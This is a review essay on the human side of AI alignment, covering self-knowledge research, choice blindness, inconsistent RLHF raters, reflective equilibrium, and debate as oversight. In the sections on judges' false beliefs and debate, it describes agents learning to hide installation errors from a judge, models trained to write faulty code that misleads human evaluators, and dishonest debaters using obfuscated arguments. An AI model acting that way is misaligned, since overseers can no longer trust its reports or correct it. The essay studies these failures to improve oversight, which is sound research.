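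Their proposal also depends on the normative assumption that the doctor's tired decisions are the mistaken ones, since it supposes that she wants a system that decides as she would when "calm and rested". Few would object, but other cases are harder. A hiring manager might say that she values applicants from a wide range of universities but strongly favour those from famous ones. Either her stated principle or her habit could be what she really wants. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing her the conflict and asking her which to change. The developer doesn't need a theory of reasoning to do this, but the manager does need to know what she wants.

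## How well people know their own reasons and wishes

A hiring manager who says she values variety but favours candidates from famous universities may not know which she wants, and may get the wrong answer if she asks herself. Most alignment methods rely at some point on people reporting what they prefer, why they prefer it or how confident they are. The results therefore depend on self-knowledge, a person's knowledge of her own beliefs, reasons, preferences and other mental states.

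People can know what they want without knowing why they want it or how firmly. A manager may know that she wants to hire an applicant without knowing that the name of his university decided her choice. She may also be wrong about how firm her wish is. On factual questions, a person judges her own certainty well if about 80% of the things she calls 80% certain turn out to be true. Preferences can't be checked against facts in this way, but a researcher can ask her to choose again a week later and see whether she repeats the choices she felt sure of.

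### Philosophers on knowing one's own mind

Descartes thought that a person could doubt whether there was a table in front of her but not whether she seemed to see one. Few philosophers now believe that people are never wrong about their own minds, but many still accept privileged access, the view that each person can know her own mental states in a way that nobody else can, and that this way is usually more reliable than other people's guesses. For example, a person can know that she expects rain without first noticing that she has packed an umbrella.

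Gareth Evans explained how people could know their own beliefs without looking inward. If someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about world politics, not your own mind, and the answer you reach is what you believe. Similarly, when a developer asks a rater which answer she prefers, she looks at the answers. She may end up with a preference she didn't have a minute earlier, because the developer has asked her to make up her mind. But she doesn't learn from this what caused her to prefer one answer over the other.

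According to Peter Carruthers, people learn what they judge, want and decide by interpreting themselves, using the same ability they use to interpret others. They have extra evidence in their own case, since they can notice their feelings, mental images and inner speech, but they still have to interpret it. If the words "I'll call her tomorrow" run through your head, you may have decided to call or may only be considering it. On this view, people can misread their own motives much as a colleague could.

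Eric Schwitzgebel doubts even people's reports of the feelings and images that Carruthers treats as evidence. Many people say they see a wide scene clearly when they look straight ahead. If a friend then slowly moves a playing card in from the side, they are surprised by how close to the centre it must come before they can name the suit. Schwitzgebel concludes that people are often wrong about their present experience, even when calm and paying attention.

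A developer can collect ratings no matter which of these philosophers is right, but she needs to know how often people are mistaken about their own reasons and wishes, and on which subjects. Psychologists have tried to find out.

### Stockings, detergent and a teacher's accent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

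In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. The pairs raised the average frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as the reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. In a third experiment, students watched a teacher with a European accent behave either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw him behave coldly found his accent irritating and said it had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the accent irritating.

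Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by applying a theory about what usually produces such choices, not by observing what produced this one. The theory is often correct. Someone who buys a coat because it is warm will say so, and she will be right even if she guessed. For many purposes, a developer who asks raters for their reasons needs only correct answers, whether the raters observed those reasons or inferred them.

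These experiments are a poor guide to how often people are wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The psychologist Peter White argued in 1987 that their thesis was untestable, because nobody could tell whether an accurate report came from introspection or from a good theory. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection who cite the stocking experiment have mistaken what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might know, for instance, that she chose the last pair because it looked more finely woven, but she would need an experiment to discover that it looked that way because it was last.

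Another difficulty is that about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the pair on the far right even if position had no effect. The experiment therefore shows that position influenced the group, but not that any particular shopper's explanation was false.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the researchers included interviews afterwards. They noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones.

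Most participants explained choosing the face they had rejected as confidently, and in as much detail, as they explained their real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fit only the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while looking at a woman who wasn't smiling. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) repeated the procedure with 80 people and compared the vocabulary of the two sets of explanations, again finding very few differences. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found a similar effect with jams and teas. People noticed at most half the swaps, even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

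These people may not have known what they wanted, or they may have changed their choice without realising it. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) compares these two readings. On the second, a person is right about what she now prefers and wrong only in thinking that she preferred it all along. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) found that the swaps affect what people choose later. If explaining why she chose a face can lead a person to prefer it, asking for her reasons is a risky way to measure her preference.

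The most damaging criticism is that people may notice the swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on a computer with pairs of colour photographs, mostly of similar scenes, and measured pupil size, since pupils widen with surprise. The 41 participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After being told about the swaps, they identified many more, bringing the total to 92%. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Ten people never spoke up, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for pictures they knew they hadn't chosen.

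This result doesn't rule out choice blindness. Someone who learns that there were swaps can pick out a swapped picture because she dislikes it now, even if she missed the swap at the time. Pupils might also widen at an unexpected picture before the person notices anything wrong. And when Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, as in the original experiments, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, compared with 83% for the photographs. In a doctoral thesis from Lund, Vogel found that people still miss false feedback when the experimenter has told them to look for it, which is hard to explain as politeness.

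Better questions may help people recall how they made a choice. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the card-swap experiment with 30 people. For one of each person's swaps, they left the card face down and interviewed the person for 17 to 45 minutes before she turned it over. The interviewer helped her relive the moment of choosing and asked what she had looked at first and what happened next, but never why. People noticed 80% of the swaps after such an interview and 33% without one. However, the interviewer knew which cards had been swapped, and spending half an hour remembering a face should make it easier to recognise. The experiment is good evidence that people can recall more of a choice than they usually do, but weaker evidence that they can find out what caused it, since nobody could check their descriptions of how they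 had decided.

### Whether raters have the preferences they report

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness in RLHF. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed the rejected answer, labeled as the worker's choice, and asked what made it better. The workers noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers noticed none. One worker had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. She then praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

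The result does not support Wu's view that the preferences used in RLHF are unstable, because the workers had recorded their choices before the swap. A worker who chose the better answer for a good reason and then missed the swap still gave the developer a correct label. About a third of the explanations fitted the answer the worker had chosen rather than the one on the screen, which suggests that some of the original judgement had survived. Testing whether a preference is stable requires asking for it twice, which Wu leaves to future work.

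Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had in effect been asked the same question more than once. In one public dataset, a person rated the same exchange of greetings with an AI system 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no opinion but gives one because someone has asked. Another rater gave an AI's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. This rater did have something to form an opinion about. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have thought of one possibility the first time and the other the second. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, because the person forms it when asked, from whatever comes to mind.

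Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't measure how common either kind is. A second dataset, in which people scored how harmful requests to an AI were, gives a better idea of how often people are inconsistent. When the same person scored two requests with the same meaning, the scores were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

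Arbitrary answers do limited harm if they are truly random. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and 30% of the labels are reversed at random. A still wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the comparisons. By the usual RLHF formula, its lead in hidden score shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but A stays ahead at any rate of random reversal below one half. Wu found the same pattern in trained models. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered a small reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Halving the average gap in score between better and worse answers took 16% reversal in the small model and 33% in a larger one. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the narrower gap.

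Errors that lean one way are worse, because they can put B ahead. The less consistent raters in the harm dataset gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones, and leaving out the most inconsistent changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Part of the link may come from the scale, since a rater who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent and as harsh as possible. They also acknowledge that they have not shown that filtering raters produces a better model. Distress may be another source of one-sided error. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that long exposure to upsetting material could shift many raters' judgement in the same direction. They propose a way to look for this effect but have not measured it.

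These findings bring Ghafouri and colleagues close to the priority claim. They argue that researchers must ask whether answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. However, they don't want to abandon RLHF, and they accept that checking the answers can accompany other work. Some checks are simple, such as showing some raters the same item again, rewording it, or reversing the order of the answers. These don't require a theory of self-knowledge, although a developer might not think of them without the psychologists who discovered non-attitudes and order effects. Developers can also train raters or change the wording of the question, which in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* made people's choices fit the developer's statistical model better. This is useful if the model describes what people want, but if it doesn't, the developer has taught them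 to give the answers she expected.

Consistency checks miss cases where raters understand the same word differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may be consistent, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. The developer has to ask them what they meant by the word.

### Choices, reasons and confidence

Comparing two answers takes less self-knowledge than explaining the choice. The rater has to respond to the difference between the answers, but she doesn't have to know what she responded to. Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right about everything, most comparisons are still usable. Their results are a bigger problem for anyone who wants an AI system to copy a person's reasoning and asks her to describe it, as Keswani and colleagues suggest for the doctor who allocates kidneys. If the doctor says she ignores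 patients' appearance, she may be reporting a theory about how doctors decide.

However, a rater's reasons can give the developer something to check that a bare choice does not. Suppose a rater says she preferred an answer because it gave the correct date of a treaty. She may be wrong about her motives and have really liked the answer's confident tone, but the developer can still look up the date. For questions of fact, the developer needs a good argument about the answer, which her explanation can provide even if it misdescribes her motives. For questions about what the rater wants, such as whether she would like a blunter assistant, the developer has no such fact to look up.

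Asking raters how confident they are in each choice may be a useful compromise. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to report a swap if they had said they were confident in the original choice. They evidently knew something about how firmly they had chosen, whether or not they knew their reasons. A developer could give less weight to choices that the rater describes as a toss-up.

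### What people would want if they knew more

If people's present wishes are confused, one can ask what they would want after more thought. The philosopher John Rawls described a method for this in ethics. Suppose a woman believes people must always keep their promises, but then comes across an injured stranger and judges that she should miss a lunch she had promised to attend. She may change the principle to allow for emergencies, and the new principle may in turn make her reconsider some past decision. When she has adjusted her principles and her judgements about cases until they agree, she is in reflective equilibrium. She doesn't need to know what caused her judgements, only whether she still accepts them. The usual objection is that principles and judgements can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria, and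 a bigot whose views are already consistent may find nothing to correct.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious idea called coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful assistant that knows this gives him box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI should similarly work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act where those wishes agree. He recognised that some corrections are much larger. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone opened it, but he might be horrified by a wish he would form only after centuries of growth.

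Irving and Askell apply the idea to one question at a time. They count an answer as good if people would endorse it after enough careful reflection, and they hope that debate between AI systems can approximate the result of that reflection. This approach doesn't require predicting what humanity will become, but it does assume that reflecting on a question leads to a definite answer.

The economist Robert Sugden thinks that correcting people's errors often doesn't reveal a settled preference. Many of his colleagues treat a person as a rational agent whose preferences are distorted by psychological errors, and they try to recover those preferences by removing the errors. Sugden and two co-authors consider Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine someone with Joe's tastes who has all the relevant information and reasons perfectly. This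 person might still feel more like cake when he sees cake first, without having made any mistake in reasoning. Removing errors therefore reveals no settled preference between cake and fruit. Fred's case is easy because he has a fixed aim and one false belief. The stocking shoppers are more like Joe, since they couldn't work out which of four identical pairs is best, however long they thought about it.

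Sugden's objection is strongest for trivial or close choices. Joe may also want to live to eighty, and this wish doesn't depend on how the counter is laid out. If he wants to eat fruit for his health and takes the cake anyway, he can regret it by his own standards. Reflection can help with such conflicts even if it can't produce a complete ranking of everything Joe might be offered. A developer who takes Sugden seriously would let an assistant correct mistakes like Fred's but leave choices like Joe's to the person making them.

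In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, Carlsmith argues that even when a person's wishes are serious, there are many ways to idealise her. She could read everything, live for a thousand years, argue with her critics or meditate alone, and each might leave her with different values. She needs a standard to say which version of herself has authority. A standard based on her current values comes from the same confused wishes she hoped to correct, but if she uses any other standard, her own wishes no longer settle the matter. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to decide what to care about and can't simply look up the answer in an ideal version of herself.

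More self-knowledge wouldn't remove this choice. The hiring manager could learn exactly how a university's name affects her and still have to decide whether to resist that effect. She again needs a normative assumption, this time about which kinds of reflection count. Some such assumptions are easy to accept. Most people would agree that they should trust what they think when sober and well informed over what they think when drunk and deceived.

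### Whether evolution undermines moral knowledge

Some philosophers argue that reflection can't be trusted because of where our values came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave them a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might be true by luck, but the person no longer has a reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors to have surviving children, whether or not those values were correct.

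Some of the arguments concern only particular values, such as the belief that human suffering matters more than animal suffering, so we can use our other values to correct them. The most ambitious version concerns all values, and Dale and Saad point out that it would leave nobody able to say what an AI should be aligned with. Even the instruction "do whatever is truly right" expresses a value judgement, so the argument would apply to it as well. But this version may discredit too much. Evolution also shaped our ability to see and count, and few people distrust arithmetic for that reason. Defenders reply that an animal that miscounted predators would have died, whereas nothing comparable happened to animals with false moral beliefs.

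A person who thinks that morality depends on human attitudes may hope that evolution has not led our moral opinions astray, since it would have shaped the moral facts too. Dale and Saad reply that people can still be mistaken on this view. Suppose someone thinks that what is right is whatever people would accept after full reflection, and she also believes that wasting food is always wrong. If she would give up that belief on learning how it evolved, then it is false by her own theory.

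If a developer only wants an AI to do what people want, learning where a wish came from gives her no reason to think people don't have it. A mother's love for her children has an obvious evolutionary explanation, but hearing it doesn't make her love them less. Debunking arguments matter to this developer if they would lead people to change their wishes, and she then faces Carlsmith's question again of which reflection to trust.

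An AI system may also encounter these arguments itself. Dale and Saad warn that if this first happens after release, the system may revise values its developers thought they had settled in training. They doubt that developers could keep the arguments from it, because a capable system can find the premises elsewhere and put them together. Teaching it to accept every such argument would be no better, since bad arguments could then change its values as easily as good ones. They favour giving several moral views a share in the system's decisions, like parties in a parliament, so that an argument against one view would reduce that view's influence without handing control to another.

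## When human judges can be trusted to evaluate AI

Philosophers may never agree on which kinds of reflection should have authority over a person's wishes, but a developer can answer a narrower question by testing how often the people who judge her AI system are right. This suggests an empirical version of the priority claim, which is that nobody can know whether an alignment method that relies on human judgement will work until somebody has measured how well people judge.

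Irving and Askell made this argument in 2019 in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. At the time, safety researchers often tested their ideas on video games and simple simulated worlds. These tests could not show how people would cope with arguments about medicine or ethics, and AI systems couldn't yet argue about those subjects. Irving and Askell therefore proposed having people play the AI systems' part. One person would argue for the truth, another would lie, and a third would try to tell who was lying. Psychologists could run these experiments without knowing any machine learning.

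"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" asks how well untrained people judge arguments, whether training helps, and whether people who judge well in one subject also do so in another. It also raises the hope of finding "superjudges", since a few amateur forecasters had predicted world events better than many professionals, year after year.

Developers can work out when to trust human judges without a finished theory of human reasoning. Irving and Askell doubt that people have a philosophically consistent set of values, and suspect that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people. They take this as a reason to do experiments, because "if humans are not simple, we must engage with their complexity". They also point out that a developer has more freedom than most social scientists. A psychologist studying everyday life has to take people as they are, but a developer can train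 her judges, replace those who do badly and rephrase the questions. If judges remain unreliable on some subject, she can have the AI system decline to answer questions about it. She may also only need to know that one way of asking is better than another, which is easier to establish than how accurate either is.

### Five bottlenecks

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris et al., 2026) names five bottlenecks in human supervision. The first is that judgement is biased and depends on context. A rater may prefer a short answer to a long one, then switch when she also sees a worse version of the long one, which makes the original long answer look good by comparison.

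People also disagree about values. In one economic game, a player gives money to a second player, who decides how much to return. Irving and Askell note that returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another, so raters from different places might disagree about what an AI player should do.

Human judges also have limited time and attention. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very capable system might take tens of millions of short human judgements. At three minutes each, ten million judgements would take 500,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 250 people.

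People also find it hard to work out what would have happened without the AI. If sales rise after an AI system lowers a shop's prices, the owner may credit the system with a rise that would have happened anyway. Finally, some outputs take expertise to check. A judge may need to know both medicine and law to decide whether malpractice caused an injury, and for some questions no single person knows enough.

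Money helps with some of these problems. A developer who is short of time can hire more raters, and she can ask a doctor and a lawyer to work together. But more raters won't correct a bias they all share, and no expert can tell her whose values should prevail. Like Irving and Askell, Voudouris and colleagues ask for measurements and better methods of supervision rather than a finished theory of the mind.

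### How a judge's false belief corrupts training

An unbiased, careful judge can still reward the wrong thing because she doesn't see everything the AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while a person sees only a log of the results. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log doesn't show the failure, and the judge has to guess what happened.

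Say that a successful installation is worth 6 points to her and no attempt is worth 0. A failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because she won't know that she has a problem. When the log is silent, she thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried. She therefore values a silent log at

0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

This score is higher than the −5 she gives an honest error message, so training teaches the agent to hide errors, even though a hidden failure is the worst outcome. Hiding errors doesn't change how a successful installation looks, so the agent loses nothing by doing it every time. Honesty would score higher only if the judge thought the chance of a hidden failure was above five in six. The agent can learn to do this without wanting to deceive her or knowing what she believes.

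Suspicious judges cause a different problem. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can choose to print a long report that the judge dislikes reading. Suppose success is worth 6 points with a silent log and 4 with the report, and no attempt is again worth 0. If the judge thinks the chance that a silent log means success is below two-thirds, the agent will learn to print the report. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and has no time left to discuss what to do next.

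They prove that if training on a judge's partial view leads to worse behaviour than training on the full facts would, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on a simple equation:

apparent value = real value + overestimate − underestimate.

Suppose training settles on behaviour that looks better to the judge than the best behaviour but is actually worse. Then she overestimates it more than she would the best behaviour, underestimates it less, or both. This theorem assumes that what she sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise.

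A developer who knew what the judge believed could correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated judge in four versions of the installation tasks. Standard RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in all four. A method given the judge's beliefs chose the right behaviour in three, once by luck. It failed in the remaining version because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the trick. The ratings therefore show only the average value of using the trick and not using it, and even a perfect account of the judge's beliefs isn't enough to determine the value of each.

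Real people don't assign a probability to every possible history of a long task, so Lang and Forré later described beliefs in terms of a few features, such as "installed" and "no errors". They also worked out when ratings are enough to reveal what a judge values. If a judge only ever believes that both features are present or that neither is, and she gives 5 points when she believes both are, the developer learns only that they are worth 5 together. If she also gives 3 points to a log that she takes to mean "installed, with errors", the developer can work out that installation is worth 3 and the absence of errors 2. This works even if her beliefs about the logs are false, as long as the developer knows what she believes and her beliefs vary enough.

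The hard part for the developer is finding out what a judge believes. Her estimate of those beliefs doesn't have to be perfect, since Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that those values can be inferred from the ratings at all. She could also rely less on the estimate by paying a few judges to examine everything the agent did, or by letting judges question the agent.

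Besides testing reading comprehension, Wen and colleagues had people judge computer programs. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. A pilot study had shown that people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers trained a model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. After the model was trained this way, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the share that were correct barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 47.9% of its programs, up from 29.6%.

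The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the students thought of. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find.

When the researchers trained a model on true correctness instead, it gave more right answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The fault therefore lay in what the training rewarded, and a developer with a thorough set of tests can avoid it without studying her raters. Since this 2024 experiment, researchers have tried using AI to help raters, but Shi and colleagues found in their panels that such help can backfire.

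### Debate as an amplifier

Debate is meant to help human judges evaluate AI better than they could alone. Developers train two AI systems to win debates against each other, hoping that it is harder to keep up a lie against a capable opponent than to expose an opponent's lie.

Irving and Askell give the example of two AI systems debating where you should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. You might not have thought of either point, but you can check both. If the first system has nothing more to say, you can also infer that it probably had no better objection, because a strong debater would have used it.

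Irving and Askell think debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who will give up a prejudice once somebody points it out should do better with debate than without it, while one who likes to have her prejudices confirmed will reward the debater who confirms them. They suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and makes those below it worse. They describe this as only an intuition, and the threshold may differ from question to question.

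Majority voting has such a threshold, according to a result called Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 11 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of this is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k),

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. The sum is about 75%. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. With 101 people the figures are about 98% and 2%.

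The calculation fails if people make the same mistakes. Suppose three-quarters of the questions are ordinary, and each person gets these right 75% of the time. The rest are trick questions, which each person gets right 15% of the time. Each person's overall accuracy is still 60%. A panel of 11 will answer 97% of the ordinary questions correctly but fewer than 1% of the trick questions, or about 72% of the total. A larger panel will do better on the ordinary questions and even worse on the trick ones, so no panel can get above 75%.

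Training can make the judges' shared errors more common, because an AI system rewarded for convincing the panel will learn to produce more of whatever fools it. Experts may be no safer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that human researchers share biases too. Before relying on the panel's votes, a developer needs to know whether the judges fail on the same questions, which she can learn by giving them all the same test.

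### What happened when people judged debates

Irving and Askell's first prototype used photographs of cats and dogs. Two debaters could see the picture, and one of them had to lie about which animal it showed. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, one pixel revealed by each. In informal games the honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel settled it. But the judge could spoil the game by asking each debater to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. This works because people find it hard to lie that fast, which might not be true of an AI system.

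They also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In an early one, the lay judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert never noticed. In a later debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest expert. These trials were meant to help design an experiment, and there were too few to estimate how accurate judges are.

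In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described more extensive tests with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics problems. Dishonest debaters could win by making an ambiguous statement early and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was a form of cross-examination. With AI debaters, developers can save a copy of the system at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't adjust its answer to suit later arguments.

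Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. Suppose the question is whether a number with hundreds of digits has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater knows that it does, because there are tests that detect factors without finding them. The liar picks some smaller number X and argues that there is no such factor below X and none above it, so there is none. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, which may be too difficult. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. But they could construct arguments with a similarly well-hidden flaw for every physics problem they were studying, and saw no way to tell these from honest ones.

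One mistake can ruin a long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has only a 1% chance of finding it. She can trust a spot check more if the conclusion would survive a few mistakes. For example, suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least 100 of the steps are. If it is false, checking 30 steps at random will reveal a false one about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions don't have arguments short enough to check in full or sturdy enough to spot-check. Long experience may justify an expert's confidence even if she can't write out her reasons in steps that a layperson can check.

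In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed new rules, called prover-estimator debate, and worked out conditions under which they avoid the problem. UK AISI lists testing these rules with people as an open task. It also wants someone to repeat the tests of cross-examination, since later experiments have left cross-examination out. Cross-examination is hard to do with human debaters because it requires a saved copy of the debater.

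By then language models could argue well enough to replace the human debaters. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that non-experts who judged debates could reach 88% accuracy on reading questions they would otherwise have struggled with. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether debate also works for people who already have strong opinions. The researchers recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In another 448, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for an answer chosen at random.

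| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over a single adviser was large for the mainstream judges, but for the sceptics it was small enough that it could have been due to chance. A single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge had started out right, with judges keeping the correct answer only 49% of the time.

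Whether debate or an adviser helps judges more depends on how often the adviser is right. According to Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 79%, well above the 70% they achieved with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful with a system that the developer has little reason to trust. The developer would also need to check whether debate still helps when the systems are usually right, because the judges' job is then to catch rare mistakes.

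Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, but not accurate enough to rely on. On the squared-gap score used in the forecasting tournaments, where lower is better, judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after listening to one adviser. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after hearing one adviser.

When GPT-4o judged the debates, it was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the people. When the researchers told it to take on the participants' backgrounds and opinions, and gave the debaters the same information, its accuracy reached 78.5%. AI judges may therefore be able to replace people on some questions, but the researchers could only discover this because scientific articles had provided the correct answers.

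Newer experiments don't always measure accuracy. *This House Debates AI*, from 2026, describes 100 debates between a language model and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate. The model, an older one called Llama 3.1, won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21. The result shows that AI systems can compete with good debaters, but the raters were judging who had argued better, which doesn't require being right.

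### Persuasion and the number of claims

If judges reward good arguing, a developer needs to know what makes AI systems persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved people's attitudes by about 14 percentage points more than a control conversation did. They beat world championship debaters by 6 points, even though the debaters had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. Coaching the debaters reduced the gap to about 4 points. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

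The systems' advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information they supply. They replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

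The total number of claims a persuader made predicted the change in attitudes better than the number of accurate claims. People mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

This is bad news for raters, even though the effects fade. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a rater gives her verdict right after reading the argument, and the developer trains on that verdict even if she later changes her mind.

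The experiments are only indirect evidence about debate. Participants gave their opinions on an issue and weren't asked to look for errors. They also heard from only one side, whereas in a debate an opponent can point out false claims. But two fast debaters could overwhelm a judge with twice as many claims. A developer could easily limit the length of each argument. This should make the systems less persuasive, but it may not make judges more accurate, because a short argument can be false too.

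### Questions without an answer key

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose right answers they know. But a developer who has the right answers can train her system on them directly, as Wen and colleagues did, and doesn't need the judge. She needs judges for questions whose answers nobody knows, and she can't measure the judges' accuracy on those questions.

In 2019, Irving and Askell proposed testing judges first on questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't, then moving gradually towards harder questions about values. This works only if skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. They note that expertise often doesn't, though they hope the ability to weigh arguments might. Researchers could partly test this hope by measuring judges' accuracy in physics and history, using the results to predict their accuracy in law, and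 checking the prediction against legal questions with known answers. If such predictions kept proving accurate across very different subjects, a developer would have some reason to trust her judges on questions she can't check.

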